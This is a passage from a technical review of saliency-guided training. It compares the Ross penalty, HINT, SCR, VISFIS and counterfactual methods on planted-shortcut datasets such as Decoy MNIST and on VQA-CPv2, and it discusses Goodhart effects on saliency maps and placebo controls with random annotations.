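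A spatial penalty can fail to stop a network from using a cue that covers the whole image. Suppose a network classifies images of 784 pixels by their average brightness, with a weight of $10/784$ on each pixel. An annotator outlines an object of 100 pixels, and the penalty removes all weight outside it. If the network now puts a weight of $10/100$ on each object pixel, the penalty is zero and the saliency map lies entirely on the object. But the network responds just as strongly as before when the weather brightens all pixels equally.

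Masks can also be incomplete. Heo and colleagues note that the masks for the skin photographs with coloured patches cover the patch but not every misleading cue. The benign images with a patch tend to show the lesion at a smaller scale, so a network may classify them easily even if it ignores the patch.

Sometimes the model should still use an unwanted cue, but in a different way. Ross and colleagues describe a model of pneumonia patients that learned to associate asthma with lower risk, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more intensively. Asthma raises the risk. Marking it as irrelevant would push its effect towards zero, which is better than the wrong sign but still underestimates the danger. A penalty on the sign of the gradient would suit this case better than a mask.

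### The map as a target

After guided training, a low saliency score on the grey square is weaker evidence that a model ignores the square. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose that with ordinary training, 90% of the models that ignore the square have low scores there, and so do 10% of the models that use it. A low score then multiplies the odds that a model ignores the square by 9. If guided training raises these shares to 99% and 90%, a low score multiplies the odds by only 1.1. The training may well have made more models ignore the square, but low scores are now little evidence that it did.

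How serious this is depends on what else the model can learn. If the digit's shape predicts the label nearly as well as the square, the network can do the task and keep the penalty low by using the shape. But if the shape is much harder to learn, a network that keeps using the square without this showing in the saliency map gets a lower loss than one that stops using it. An experiment with planted shortcuts supports this concern.

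Quintin proposes using this pressure to test saliency methods. The test would mark every feature that could help with a task and penalise the map's scores on all of them until they were very low. A network could then stay accurate only by using information that the map doesn't show, so higher accuracy would indicate a worse saliency method. Quintin nevertheless favours training models to fit their maps, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce the most interpretable model possible. The SGT procedure is an example: its loss requires the output to stay the same when low-scoring features change. Unlike a penalty that moves the map towards a human mask, this requirement directly rules out some unfaithful maps.

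The usual reply to the Goodhart argument is to check the model with a separate method. Ross and colleagues compared their gradient maps with LIME, which is not part of their loss. Quintin would have preferred a deletion test. A separate check is useful only if it can detect what the training map misses. For the cubic model, recomputing the plain gradient would again give zero at the training points, but an occlusion test that sets $x_2$ to 0 would lower the logit from 3 to 0. The check must also not be used for model selection, because a developer who tries twenty penalty strengths and keeps the model with the best LIME maps has made LIME a target too.

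## Experiments with planted shortcuts

With natural data, it is hard to tell whether a network has stopped using a shortcut, because nobody has a full list of the cues it might be using. If researchers plant the shortcut themselves, they know which cue is false and where it is, so they can draw perfect annotation masks. They can also break the link between the cue and the label at test time, and train a second network on data without the cue to show how accurate a network could be if it ignored the cue.

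### The first results

Most later experiments build on Decoy MNIST, the digits with grey squares. The network that Ross and colleagues trained scored only 55% on it. Training with the Ross penalty on the squares raised accuracy to 96%, the same as on ordinary digits. Even without the penalty, the network did much better than the 10% expected from guessing. Ross and colleagues think this is partly because the rule linking shade to digit is not simple and the digits are not very complex, so the network learned something about both the rule and the digits.

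Ross and colleagues also built a tabular dataset, Iris-Cancer. Each of its 100 examples joins 30 measurements of a breast tumour to four measurements of an iris flower, and the flower's species always matches the tumour's class. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, networks trained without a penalty averaged 92% accuracy, which fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. Networks trained with a penalty on those measurements were almost equally accurate with and without them. But anyone who knew that the flowers were irrelevant could have deleted those four columns before training, and anyone with a mask of the grey squares could have painted over them. The researchers did not compare the penalty with either method, so their results show that it works but not that it is better than editing the data.

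With their toy images of 5 by 5 pixels, 50 annotation masks were enough to switch networks from one rule to another. Masks may also reduce the number of training images needed. With a penalty on every pixel except the four corners, networks reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. The benefit depends on what the mask rules out. Penalising only the corners, which left networks with the harder rule about the top row, lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough.

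The find-another-explanation method, which penalises whatever the previous network relied on, also worked on both datasets without human masks. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits. On Iris-Cancer, later networks were less accurate on the training data but more accurate on the test data without flowers. But the method does not indicate when to stop. By the last round on Decoy MNIST, some networks had started using the squares again, and test accuracy on the newsgroup posts was unstable from round to round. Someone without shifted test data would have to pick the right network by looking at the saliency maps.

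### Harder versions of the same test

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) made the missing comparison with edited data in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. They trained small convolutional networks on Decoy MNIST and on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which has the same grey squares on pictures of clothing. One of their methods, a form of rationale-based augmentation, adds a copy of each training image with the square randomised. The table gives accuracy on test images with random squares.

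| Training | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| Ordinary, on images with squares | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Ross penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Similar penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% |
| Added copies with randomised squares | 98.9% | 87.7% |

The Ross penalty and the added copies both remove nearly all the damage. When the researchers marked only half of each square, the Ross penalty still gained 19.6 points on the digits, against 19.9 with full masks. The gain from the added copies fell from 20.0 points to 6.7, because half of the square was still visible in them. The Ross penalty also needed only a few dozen masks, far fewer than the copies, but it took about five times as long as ordinary training, while adding copies took about twice as long.

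HINT did not help on the clothing images. It rewards saliency on the object but does not penalise saliency on the square, so a network can satisfy it while still using both. This may not fully explain the result, because HINT gained 21 points on the clothing images when the masks covered only half of each object. Friedrich and colleagues used a simplified HINT that compares the saliency map directly with the mask instead of comparing rankings, and it seems to have been unstable in their experiments.

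Combining methods rarely helped. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) tested nine pairings of explanatory interactive machine learning (XIL) methods on the same two datasets. On the clothing dataset, only CDEP with the Grad-CAM penalty beat the better of its two methods, reaching 81.2% accuracy. The Ross penalty with HINT matched the Ross penalty alone on the clothing dataset, at 89.4%, but was less accurate than the Ross penalty alone on the digits, at 94.4%.

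The original Decoy MNIST, with its square in the corner, may be too easy a test. Heo and colleagues found that all the methods did equally well on it, so they designed a harder version whose decoy fills half the image, appears on either side of the digit, and indicates a wrong digit at test time. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 15.1%. The Ross penalty raised this to 72.5%, but accuracy on the worst digit was only 46.2%. CDEP reached 14.5%, and a penalty on integrated gradients reached 26.7%.

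Training on changed decoy pixels, without any saliency map, also gave mixed results. Adding random noise to the decoy raised accuracy to only 29.5%. Training on the most harmful changes to the decoy that a search could find raised it to 67.6%. Adding the Ross penalty to this search raised it to 96.9%, with 95.8% for the worst digit. This is strong evidence that a loss on the saliency map can improve accuracy beyond what changing the inputs achieves, at least when the cue covers hundreds of pixels and no simple search can cover all the ways they might change.

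The Ross penalty was also much more sensitive to its weight in this version than on the original digits. In a separate test, accuracy was 64.1% at $\lambda = 10$ and between 39% and 50% at the five other weights tried, from 5 to 1,000. The combined method was less sensitive, and its accuracy stayed above 95% for weights between 0.1 and 1.5.

A mask can mark the region that each of these decoys occupies. In the coloured digits of Rieger and colleagues, however, the cue and the digit share the same pixels. CDEP was the only method in their comparison that reduced the reliance on colour, and only partially, while the Ross penalty and expected gradients did not reduce it.

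### Three kinds of shortcut in one dataset

The shortcuts in these studies predict the training labels perfectly, and each study uses different images, so it is difficult to tell which features of a shortcut make it hard to remove. Dembinsky and colleagues varied the kind and strength of the shortcut while keeping the task the same. They took items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, resized and rotated them at random, and pasted them onto CIFAR-10 photographs. The network has to identify the item. Each dataset has one of three shortcuts, or none:

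- a coloured square in the upper-left corner, similar to markers in some medical images
- the subject of the background photograph, so that coats, for example, might usually appear in front of ships
- a colour cast over the whole image, similar to the differences between scanners or hospitals

The cue matches the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set of 5,000 images keeps this match rate. Another assigns the cue at random, which gives a match rate of 10% because there are ten classes.

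The gap between the two test accuracies shows how much a network relies on the cue. Suppose a network follows the cue on a share $q$ of the images and identifies the item correctly on a share $a$ of the rest. At a match rate of 95%,

$$A_{\text{same}} = 0.95q + a(1 - q), \qquad A_{\text{random}} = 0.10q + a(1 - q)$$

and the gap is $0.85q$. With $a = 0.85$ and $q = 0.2$, the network scores 87% on the first test set and 70% on the second. If training halves $q$, the scores become 86% and 77.5%. A small loss of accuracy on data with the shortcut intact can therefore be a sign of success.

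Dembinsky and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, from scratch, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from weights pretrained on ImageNet. They tested four terms from the VisFIS loss separately, using the outline of the clothing item as the annotation mask. Sufficiency and Uncertainty are forms of rationale-based augmentation, and Invariance and Alignment are attribution constraints on the gradient map.

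| Term | What it adds to training | Accuracy with random cues | Saliency on the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | correct answers when only the item is visible | clearest gains, for squares and strong background cues | modest gains |
| Uncertainty | uniform predictions when the item is covered | rarely improves | no consistent gain |
| Invariance | a penalty on the share of saliency outside the item | small, inconsistent gains | large gains |
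| Alignment | a reward for similarity between map and mask | small, inconsistent gains | large gains |

They tried five weights between 0.05 and 1 for each term, with five random starting points per weight and ten for the unguided networks. They also tested all four terms together, using the weight chosen for each term separately.

Unguided networks used the shortcuts, as intended. As the match rate rose, they became more accurate on the first test set and less accurate on the second, especially with the square and the colour cast. Rationale-based augmentation raised accuracy with random cues by up to 4.8 points on average, and attribution constraints by at most 1.6. Most of the gains came at high match rates, when the networks relied more on the shortcut and there was more to correct. Without a shortcut, none of the terms made a notable difference. The transformer started out more accurate,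 so it had less room to improve, but it showed the same pattern.

Sufficiency helped less with the colour cast, because hiding everything except the item removes a corner square or a background but leaves a blue tint on the item itself. The two attribution constraints came closer to Sufficiency here, although their gains were still small. The combined loss improved some of the networks trained with squares. Elsewhere, it often lost part of the gain from a single term, and it tended to lower accuracy on the first test set more.

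### Testing the item and the cue separately

A network may score higher with random cues because it relies less on the shortcut or because it has become better at recognising clothing. To distinguish between these, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network on two more sets of images. The first shows only the clothing item, on a plain background in the dataset's average colour. The second shows only the cue, which now always matches the class, so a network that fully relies on it could score 100%. Their measure, foreground preference, is the accuracy on the first set minus the accuracy on the second.

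Unguided ResNet18 networks trained with the corner square did better on the square alone than on the clothing alone, even at a match rate of 50%. For backgrounds and colour casts, the networks relied mostly on the clothing at 50% and more on the cue at 95%. Sufficiency shifted networks towards the clothing most reliably, again for squares and strong background cues. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the cue alone, but often lowered it on the clothing too. The attribution constraints improved foreground preference in some settings, but less consistently.

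Sufficiency has an advantage in this comparison because it trains the network on images of the item against the average background, and the clothing-only test uses the same kind of image. Some of its improvement may therefore come from familiarity with such images rather than from a change in what the network uses in ordinary ones. Uncertainty has a similar advantage on images without an item, as does the combined loss, which contains both terms and often greatly reduced accuracy on the cue alone. The test set with random cues avoids this problem because its images look like the training images. Sufficiency also did best there, so familiarity cannot account for its whole lead.

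### Maps that improved more than the models

The attribution constraints did much better on plausibility. They raised Importance Mass, the share of total saliency that lies on the item, by up to 14 points on average. Dembinsky and colleagues computed maps with six methods to see whether the gain was limited to the kind of map used in training. The gains were similar for the three methods that use gradients (gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients), but weaker and less consistent for the three that change the input and observe the output (occlusion, LIME and SHAP).

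If the networks had stopped using the background, all six methods should have shown it, apart from their own errors. The weak transfer suggests that training changed the gradients more than it changed the networks' response to larger edits. Intersection over union between the maps and the item's outline also improved less than Importance Mass, so the saliency had moved onto the item without consistently matching its shape.

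Friedrich and colleagues found better transfer on the digits. They measured the share of the grey square that a map highlights, counting a pixel as highlighted if its score exceeds the average over all test maps. The Ross penalty reduced this share from 23.1% to 0.0% for gradient maps, from 38.7% to 13.3% for Grad-CAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. Since the penalised network was as accurate as one trained without squares, the 32.1% may largely reflect errors in LIME. Measuring the same share for the network trained without squares would have helped test this explanation.

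Faithfulness did not improve reliably in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments. They measured it with the deletion test, which they ran in both orders. At each step $i$, $M_i$ is the share of images that keep their original prediction after the highest-scoring pixels have gone, and $L_i$ is the share that keep it after the lowest-scoring pixels have gone. The score for $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

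This is the Decaying Degradation Score, whose weights $w_i$ are largest for the early steps. For pixel maps, each of the 20 steps removes 5% of the pixels, and the tenth step has about a sixth of the first step's weight.

The Invariance and Alignment terms raised the faithfulness score in some cases, mainly for gradient-based maps of ResNet18, while Sufficiency often lowered it. With background cues at a match rate of 95%, Sufficiency improved both accuracy with random cues and foreground preference, but lowered the faithfulness score for all six kinds of map. Guided training raised the score more often for the transformer, though no term was consistently best.

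The most striking case is ResNet18 trained with the corner square at a 95% match rate and the combined loss. Accuracy with random cues rose, the network did better on the clothing alone and worse on the square alone, and its maps shifted onto the clothing. These results suggest that the network had learned to use the right evidence, but the faithfulness score fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues think that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour. If so, the maps would understate how much the network still depended on the square.

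Another reason is that a network using a small square is easier to explain. Suppose the square takes up less than 5% of the image and a network relies on nothing else. A good map ranks the square first, so removing the highest-ranked pixels changes every prediction at step 1, while removing the lowest-ranked pixels changes none until the end. The score is then about 5.5, the maximum for 20 steps. Now suppose another network recognises a coat by its overall shape and keeps its prediction until 30% of the pixels are gone, whichever pixels are removed first. No map of this network can score above 1.8. The score can therefore fall when a network switches from the square to the coat, even if its maps remain as accurate as possible.

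Both explanations fit the reported results. One could distinguish between them by searching for the pixels whose removal changes each network's prediction fastest, then comparing the maps with the resulting ranking. Computing the maps from differences between class scores would also help, because all six methods explained the score of a single class before conversion to probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that training can change this score without changing any prediction.

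### How the design affects the comparison

According to the study's main text, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight of each term by accuracy on the test set with random cues, then reported accuracy on the same images. According to an appendix, however, they tuned the weights on validation data. If the main text is right, the reported gains are somewhat too high. Suppose a term has no effect and the measured accuracies for its five weights differ only by random error. The best of the five would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above their true value, so a standard deviation of half a point would produce an apparent gain of about 0.6 points. An error of that size matters for a gain of 1.6 points but much less for a gain of 4.8 points.

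Dembinsky and colleagues chose weights in the same way when there was no shortcut and found no notable improvement, which suggests that this effect was small. Random error may be larger, though, for networks trained with strong shortcuts. All four terms had the same number of attempts, so the selection does not obviously favour Sufficiency over the attribution constraints.

The range of weights is a more serious concern for the comparison. The Invariance penalty is a share of the total saliency, so it cannot exceed 1, and with a weight of at most 1 it adds at most 1 to the loss. Dembinsky and colleagues report that the penalty ranged from about the size of the classification loss to a hundredth of it, especially for the transformer. Ross and colleagues' rule is that the two should be roughly equal, within a factor of ten, so some of the constraints may have been too weak. However, Dembinsky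 and colleagues found that small weights already changed the maps and that larger ones added little, though accuracy might have responded differently to a stronger penalty.

The masks may also help explain why the Ross penalty looks so much better in the earlier studies. On Decoy MNIST, the mask marks the grey square, so the penalty applies directly to the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues' mask marks the clothing, and their penalty covers everything else. If they had masked only the corner square, the whole penalty would have fallen on the shortcut. With their mask, a network can reduce the penalty by lowering its gradients across the photograph while keeping some on the square. Their test is closer to the situation of a user who has not identified the shortcut and can only provide a mask of the object, whereas Ross and colleagues' test is closer to that of someone who already knows what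 to remove.

Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They did not tune the four weights of the combined loss together, so their results may underestimate what it can achieve. Heo and colleagues' large gain from a combination supports this possibility. The images are also artificial, with a clean boundary between item and background and a mask that is always correct, whereas real masks have errors and real data often contain several shortcuts at once.

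### Choosing a method without shifted data

Heo and colleagues chose their settings on validation images with misleading decoys, and Friedrich and colleagues chose theirs by test accuracy. In practice, a developer usually has only data in which the shortcut still works. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods on small datasets of artificial and real images, with strong shortcuts that were also present in the validation data. They found that they could not choose settings reliably because too few validation images contradicted the shortcut. They argue that earlier studies overestimated practical robustness because their validation data contained many such images.

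If the 5,000 validation images in Dembinsky and colleagues' data have the same 95% match rate as the training data, the cue is wrong in about 250 of them. For a network that gets 70% of these right, the standard error of its measured accuracy on those images is about 2.9 points. That is larger than the average gain from the attribution constraints, so a developer could easily choose the wrong weight, even after identifying those images. The standard error would be larger still with the smaller datasets that Delzer and Bender have in mind.

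Despite this, Delzer and Bender found that methods based on explanations generally did better than two established methods that rely instead on labels for each combination of class and shortcut. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses an altered image as the explanation instead of a saliency map. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. One of the paper's datasets consists of photographs of faces in which a copyright tag is more visible when the person is smiling. For each photograph, a generative model makes a small change that reverses the network's prediction. A teacher, who may be a person, then checks whether the smile has changed. If only the tag has changed, the altered image joins the training data with its original label, and the network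 trains again.

Bender and colleagues report that this method beat the others they tried on five datasets. One of those others, RR-ClArC, penalises the network's sensitivity to the shortcut, as the Ross penalty does, but specifies the shortcut as a direction in the network's internal representation instead of a region of pixels. The result agrees with Dembinsky and colleagues' finding that changing the training images works better than constraining the explanation. However, Bender helped develop the winning method and co-wrote both studies. In large experiments, a model trained on data without the shortcut can also replace the human teacher, but a real user would not have such data.

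The method offers a way to choose settings without shifted data. Bender and colleagues generate altered images from the validation set and count how many the teacher accepts as showing a real change in the relevant feature. If a network still uses the copyright tag, its altered images will tend to change the tag and not the smile, so the teacher will accept few of them even if validation accuracy is high. The check also covers cues that nobody marked in advance, including changes of colour and size, which Bender and colleagues say a saliency map can miss.

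## Experiments with random and irrelevant guidance

Training a network with annotations can improve it for reasons unrelated to what the annotations mark. The extra loss term may slow the fit to the training data, shrink gradients or add noise, and any of these can raise accuracy on shifted data. Comparing guided with ordinary training cannot separate these side effects from the benefit of relying on the right regions. A control experiment keeps the loss, its weight and the training examples the same, but replaces the annotations with random or deliberately wrong ones. If accuracy rises just as much, the gain did not come from using the right regions.

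Some experiments with planted shortcuts pass a version of this control. On Ross and colleagues' toy images, the same penalty helped or hurt depending on which pixels it covered, so the content of the masks mattered. The control gave a very different result in visual question answering, where researchers had reported large gains from several methods that used human guidance.

### Questions whose usual answers change

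A network for visual question answering chooses its answer from a long fixed list, and can often guess it from the question alone. The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalises such guessing by rearranging an older dataset, VQAv2, so that each type of question has different answer frequencies in the training and test sets. For example, the more common answer to yes/no questions is "no" in the training set and "yes" in the test set.

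A weakness of this design is that a network's test score can rise even if the network still ignores the picture. Suppose "no" is correct for 70% of the yes/no questions in training and 30% in the test. A network that always answers "no" scores 30% in the test. If something makes it answer at random instead, its test score rises to 50%.

Two saliency-guided training methods, HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), had raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points. HINT uses a ranking loss on human attention. SCR, by Wu and Mooney, uses people's written explanations to divide image regions into influential and non-influential ones. It penalises the network if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one. A later training phase also penalises the network if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one.

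### Human, reversed and random scores

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested both methods with false guidance. They fine-tuned a trained network called UpDn on the examples with human annotations. In one condition they reversed the human scores, so a score of 0.9 became 0.1. In another they gave every region a random score between 0 and 1, and in a third they drew new random scores every epoch. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on VQA-CPv2.

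| Guidance | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human scores | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Reversed scores | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, new every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

False guidance worked as well as human guidance. For each method, test accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points between versions, and none of these differences was statistically significant, whereas the gain over UpDn was 8 or 9 points. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human scores agreed with the false versions (both right or both wrong) on 90% to 92% of the test questions, and with UpDn on 84%.

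Shrestha and colleagues then removed the guidance altogether. They added a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, whether or not the answer is correct:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. $P$ contains the network's scores for the answers, and $A$ contains the correct scores. Fine-tuning with this loss on a fixed 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, and using all the data gave 48.2%. The penalty uses no saliency maps or annotations.

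Most of the gain came from yes/no questions. HINT with human scores raised accuracy on them from 41.1% to 65.2%, while fixed random scores raised it to 66.9% and the penalty without guidance to 69.8%. HINT's accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions with numerical answers, and from 47.2% to 47.5% on all other questions. The averages imply that yes/no questions make up about 30% of the test, so they account for about 7 points of HINT's 8-point gain. They are also the questions on which a network can gain most just by losing its bias towards "no".

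SCR's overall accuracy was the same with human and random scores, but its accuracy on individual question types differed. On questions with neither yes/no nor numerical answers, its accuracy was 48.0% with human scores and 45.1% with random ones. On yes/no questions, it was 70.3% with human scores and 74.7% with random ones. Human guidance may therefore have preserved some ability to answer open questions.

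Human guidance also had some effect on the saliency maps, though they were still far from the human ones. The rank correlation between the network's scores and the human scores was 0.01 for UpDn, 0.05 for HINT with fixed random scores and 0.10 for HINT with human scores. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as grounded if the region with the highest gradient was among the three most relevant regions. With human guidance, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were grounded. Both figures are better than chance, since a region picked at random from 36, a common number for such networks, would qualify about 8% of the time. The measure assumes that the gradient is faithful, so it may have missed some answers that depended on the right region.

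### Why false guidance helped

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning anything that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. They argue that the extra loss makes the network rely less on how often each answer appeared in training, which helps when those frequencies change. Training accuracy fell by at least 6 points in every fine-tuned version. On VQAv2, where the frequencies stay the same, HINT with human scores lowered accuracy on held-out questions from 64.4% to 61.3%.

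They argue that a truly grounded network would improve on both training and test data, but a network that stops using a shortcut can lose accuracy wherever the shortcut still works, as the experiments with planted shortcuts showed. Falling training accuracy is therefore consistent with either explanation. The much stronger evidence is that false guidance produced the same gain.

HINT's loss, which adds up the score differences of wrongly ordered pairs of regions, suggests one way this could happen. If the target order is random and changes every epoch, each pair is wrong half the time, whatever order the network chooses. The average loss is then

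$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \left| \alpha_r - \alpha_{r'} \right|$$

where $\alpha_r$ is the network's score for region $r$. The network can lower it only by making its scores more alike, for example by shrinking all its gradients. This agrees with a guess by Quintin that random guidance helps by limiting the size of the gradients, which makes the network's behaviour smoother. Smaller gradients cannot be the whole explanation, however, unless the penalty without guidance also shrinks them, because it contains no gradient term and was just as effective.

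Forgetting also doesn't fully explain the gain. Suppose a network receives only the type of question, and an answer is correct for a share $q$ of such questions in training. The score that minimises the ordinary loss is $q$, and with the extra penalty it becomes $q/(1 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, scores of 0.7 for "no" and 0.3 for "yes" fall to 0.35 and 0.15, so "no" still has the higher score. If training reached this minimum, the network would give the same answers as before. The gain must therefore depend on how the weights change during a short fine-tuning run, and the experiments don't show in detail how this happens.

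On VQAv2, HINT's accuracy fell to about 59.5% with random scores, nearly 2 points below its accuracy with human scores. SCR did no better with human scores than with random ones. The control therefore rules out better grounding as the explanation for the gains on VQA-CPv2, but it doesn't rule out every benefit of human guidance.

### A method that did worse with random guidance

Ying and colleagues included this control when they tested VISFIS. Two of its four terms, Sufficiency and Uncertainty, hide regions of the image, while Invariance and Alignment apply a loss to the saliency map.

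They used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact object masks, while GQA and VQA-HAT have photographs. They grouped the questions by their first few words and split each group between two sets, with 80% in one and 20% in the other. The training data and ordinary test came from one set, and the shifted test came from the other. They chose settings using only unshifted data. For VQA-HAT, the main results exclude yes/no and numerical questions, so a network cannot gain just by changing how often it answers "no". The table gives UpDn's accuracy on the ordinary and shifted tests.

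| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% / 36.8% | 51.8% / 31.8% | 37.5% / 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden | 71.7% / 39.1% | 51.6% / 31.7% | 38.0% / 29.3% |
| HINT | 71.3% / 38.0% | 51.4% / 32.0% | 36.9% / 27.4% |
| SCR | 71.5% / 37.3% | 51.5% / 31.6% | 37.2% / 28.3% |
| VISFIS | 72.8% / 43.8% | 54.8% / 34.9% | 38.8% / 31.2% |
| VISFIS, random annotations | 69.7% / 33.3% | 49.8% / 29.9% | 37.2% / 27.5% |

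VISFIS improved accuracy on all six tests, and the improvement disappeared with random annotations. The accuracy of LXMERT, a larger network, rose only from 73.8% to 74.8% on shifted CLEVR-XAI data, and fell to 71.8% with random annotations. The gain also depended on how the data were split. When Ying and colleagues split CLEVR-XAI in three other ways, UpDn gained between 2.4 and 3.4 points on shifted data, compared with 7.0 in the main experiment.

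HINT and SCR did not significantly beat the better of the two methods that use no annotations on any of these tests. The loss weight may be part of the reason. Ying and colleagues chose a weight of 0.001 for both HINT and SCR, based on accuracy on unshifted data, whereas Shrestha and colleagues used a weight of 2 for HINT. The two implementations may scale the loss differently, but choosing settings on unshifted data tends to favour a weak penalty.

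Random annotations made the network worse than ordinary training did, so they were not a neutral control. Each example kept the same random regions throughout training. To satisfy sufficiency, the network may therefore have to answer a question about a red cube with the cube hidden every time it sees that example. Because random annotations do harm, a method can beat this control even if correct annotations help little.

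Hiding a new random selection of regions each time is a fairer control for Sufficiency. On shifted CLEVR-XAI data, this raised accuracy from 36.8% to 39.1%, compared with 40.9% when the hidden regions were those that human annotations marked as unimportant. Random hiding therefore produced more than half of Sufficiency's gain without using any information about which regions mattered.

Ying and colleagues also randomised the annotations for one term at a time. The full method's accuracy on shifted data was 43.8%. It fell to 36.7% with random annotations for Sufficiency, 39.6% for Alignment and 41.9% for Uncertainty, but rose slightly to 44.2% for Invariance. Invariance is the term most similar to the Ross penalty, and any contribution it made to accuracy did not depend on penalising the right regions.

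Alignment did better in this test. Sufficiency and Uncertainty, with no loss on the saliency map, scored 41.5%. Adding Invariance and Alignment with human annotations raised the score to 43.8%, but randomising the annotations for Alignment lowered it to 39.6%. This is evidence that a loss on the map can help because of what people marked, although the gain over Sufficiency and Uncertainty was only about 2 points. Dembinsky and colleagues retested the four terms with planted shortcuts and found smaller and less consistent gains from Alignment.

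### Plausible maps and correct answers

Selvaraju and colleagues assumed that guidance improves accuracy by making saliency maps more plausible, meaning more like human ones. Ying and colleagues argue that this works only where the maps are faithful. They grouped 4 million test predictions on CLEVR-XAI by the faithfulness of their maps, which they tested by keeping or removing each map's highest-scoring regions. Among the most faithful maps, predictions were correct about 90% of the time when the maps were most plausible and about 12.5% of the time when they were least plausible. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

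This pattern makes sense, because a faithful map that marks the wrong object shows that the network used the wrong object. But it is a correlation across individual predictions, and does not establish that making maps more plausible makes a network more accurate. Across whole models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with an uncertainty of 0.19. VISFIS was the most accurate method, but its maps were less plausible than those from ordinary training, with a rank correlation to the human scores of 0.23 compared with 0.29.

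Ying and colleagues also tried to predict which models would do well on shifted data. They measured how accurate each model was with only the important regions visible, how uncertain it was without them, and how little its answers changed when unimportant regions changed. Accuracy on unshifted data alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data, and adding the three measures did not improve the prediction.

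### Tests that do not require the picture

A gain that passes the placebo control still may not come from better use of the image if models can answer the test questions correctly without it. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examines four tests with shifted answer distributions, including VQA-CPv2 and two based on Ying and colleagues' splits of GQA and VQA-HAT. Reich and Schultz reason that a correct answer should require both relying on the relevant part of the image and reasoning correctly about it, so in an ideal test almost no answers would be correct without good grounding.

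All four tests fell far short of this. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36% of the questions correctly with bad grounding and 14% correctly with good grounding. Across the four tests and two types of network, 64% to 78% of correct answers had bad grounding. Changing the answer frequencies removes one way of guessing but leaves many others. A network's accuracy on these tests can therefore rise without better grounding, and its grounding can improve without raising accuracy if it still reasons badly.

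Reich and Schultz built a stricter test, GQA-AUG, by changing the relevant object and leaving the question alone. If the correct answer is "cat", they alter the description of the animal in the network's input so that the correct answer becomes "dog" or "bird". Such changes are easy because the input describes objects in words. A network that guesses from the question will give the same answer after the change. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% on the original inputs to 16.3% on the altered ones, and only 3.7% of its answers were correct with bad grounding. A system that finds the answer with explicit rules scored 81.2% on the altered inputs.

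Ordinary networks could learn to do much better. UpDn reached 64.4% on the altered questions when Reich and Schultz corrected the descriptions of relevant objects in its training inputs. This method, called Infusion, changes the inputs and puts no loss on the saliency map. It may have an advantage on this test because the training and test inputs both contain edited descriptions that match the answer. The comparison did not include HINT, SCR or VISFIS, so it is unknown whether guidance from saliency maps would help on a test that requires the picture.

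### Other claims that need the control

SGT uses no annotations, so it needs a different placebo. Because it masks the features with the lowest gradients, the natural control is to mask the same share of features at random and keep the rest of the training identical. No published study appears to have made this exact comparison.

Ying and colleagues came closest, in an appendix that lists CLEVR-XAI results for SGT and for training with randomly hidden regions. SGT scored 71.5% on ordinary data and 37.7% on shifted data, while random hiding scored 71.7% and 39.1%. These results give no sign that choosing regions by gradient helped, though they do not establish that random hiding is better, since the uncertainty is about 1 point for the shifted results.

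SGT and random hiding also had similar effects on measures of faithfulness. When only the highest-scoring regions remained, the network's confidence in its prediction fell by 35 points after ordinary training, but rose by 7 points after SGT and by 5 after random hiding. Both methods train the network on incomplete inputs, which could account for most of this change. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods may have hidden different proportions of the regions, and because random hiding trains the network to predict the correct label, while SGT trains it to keep its output unchanged.

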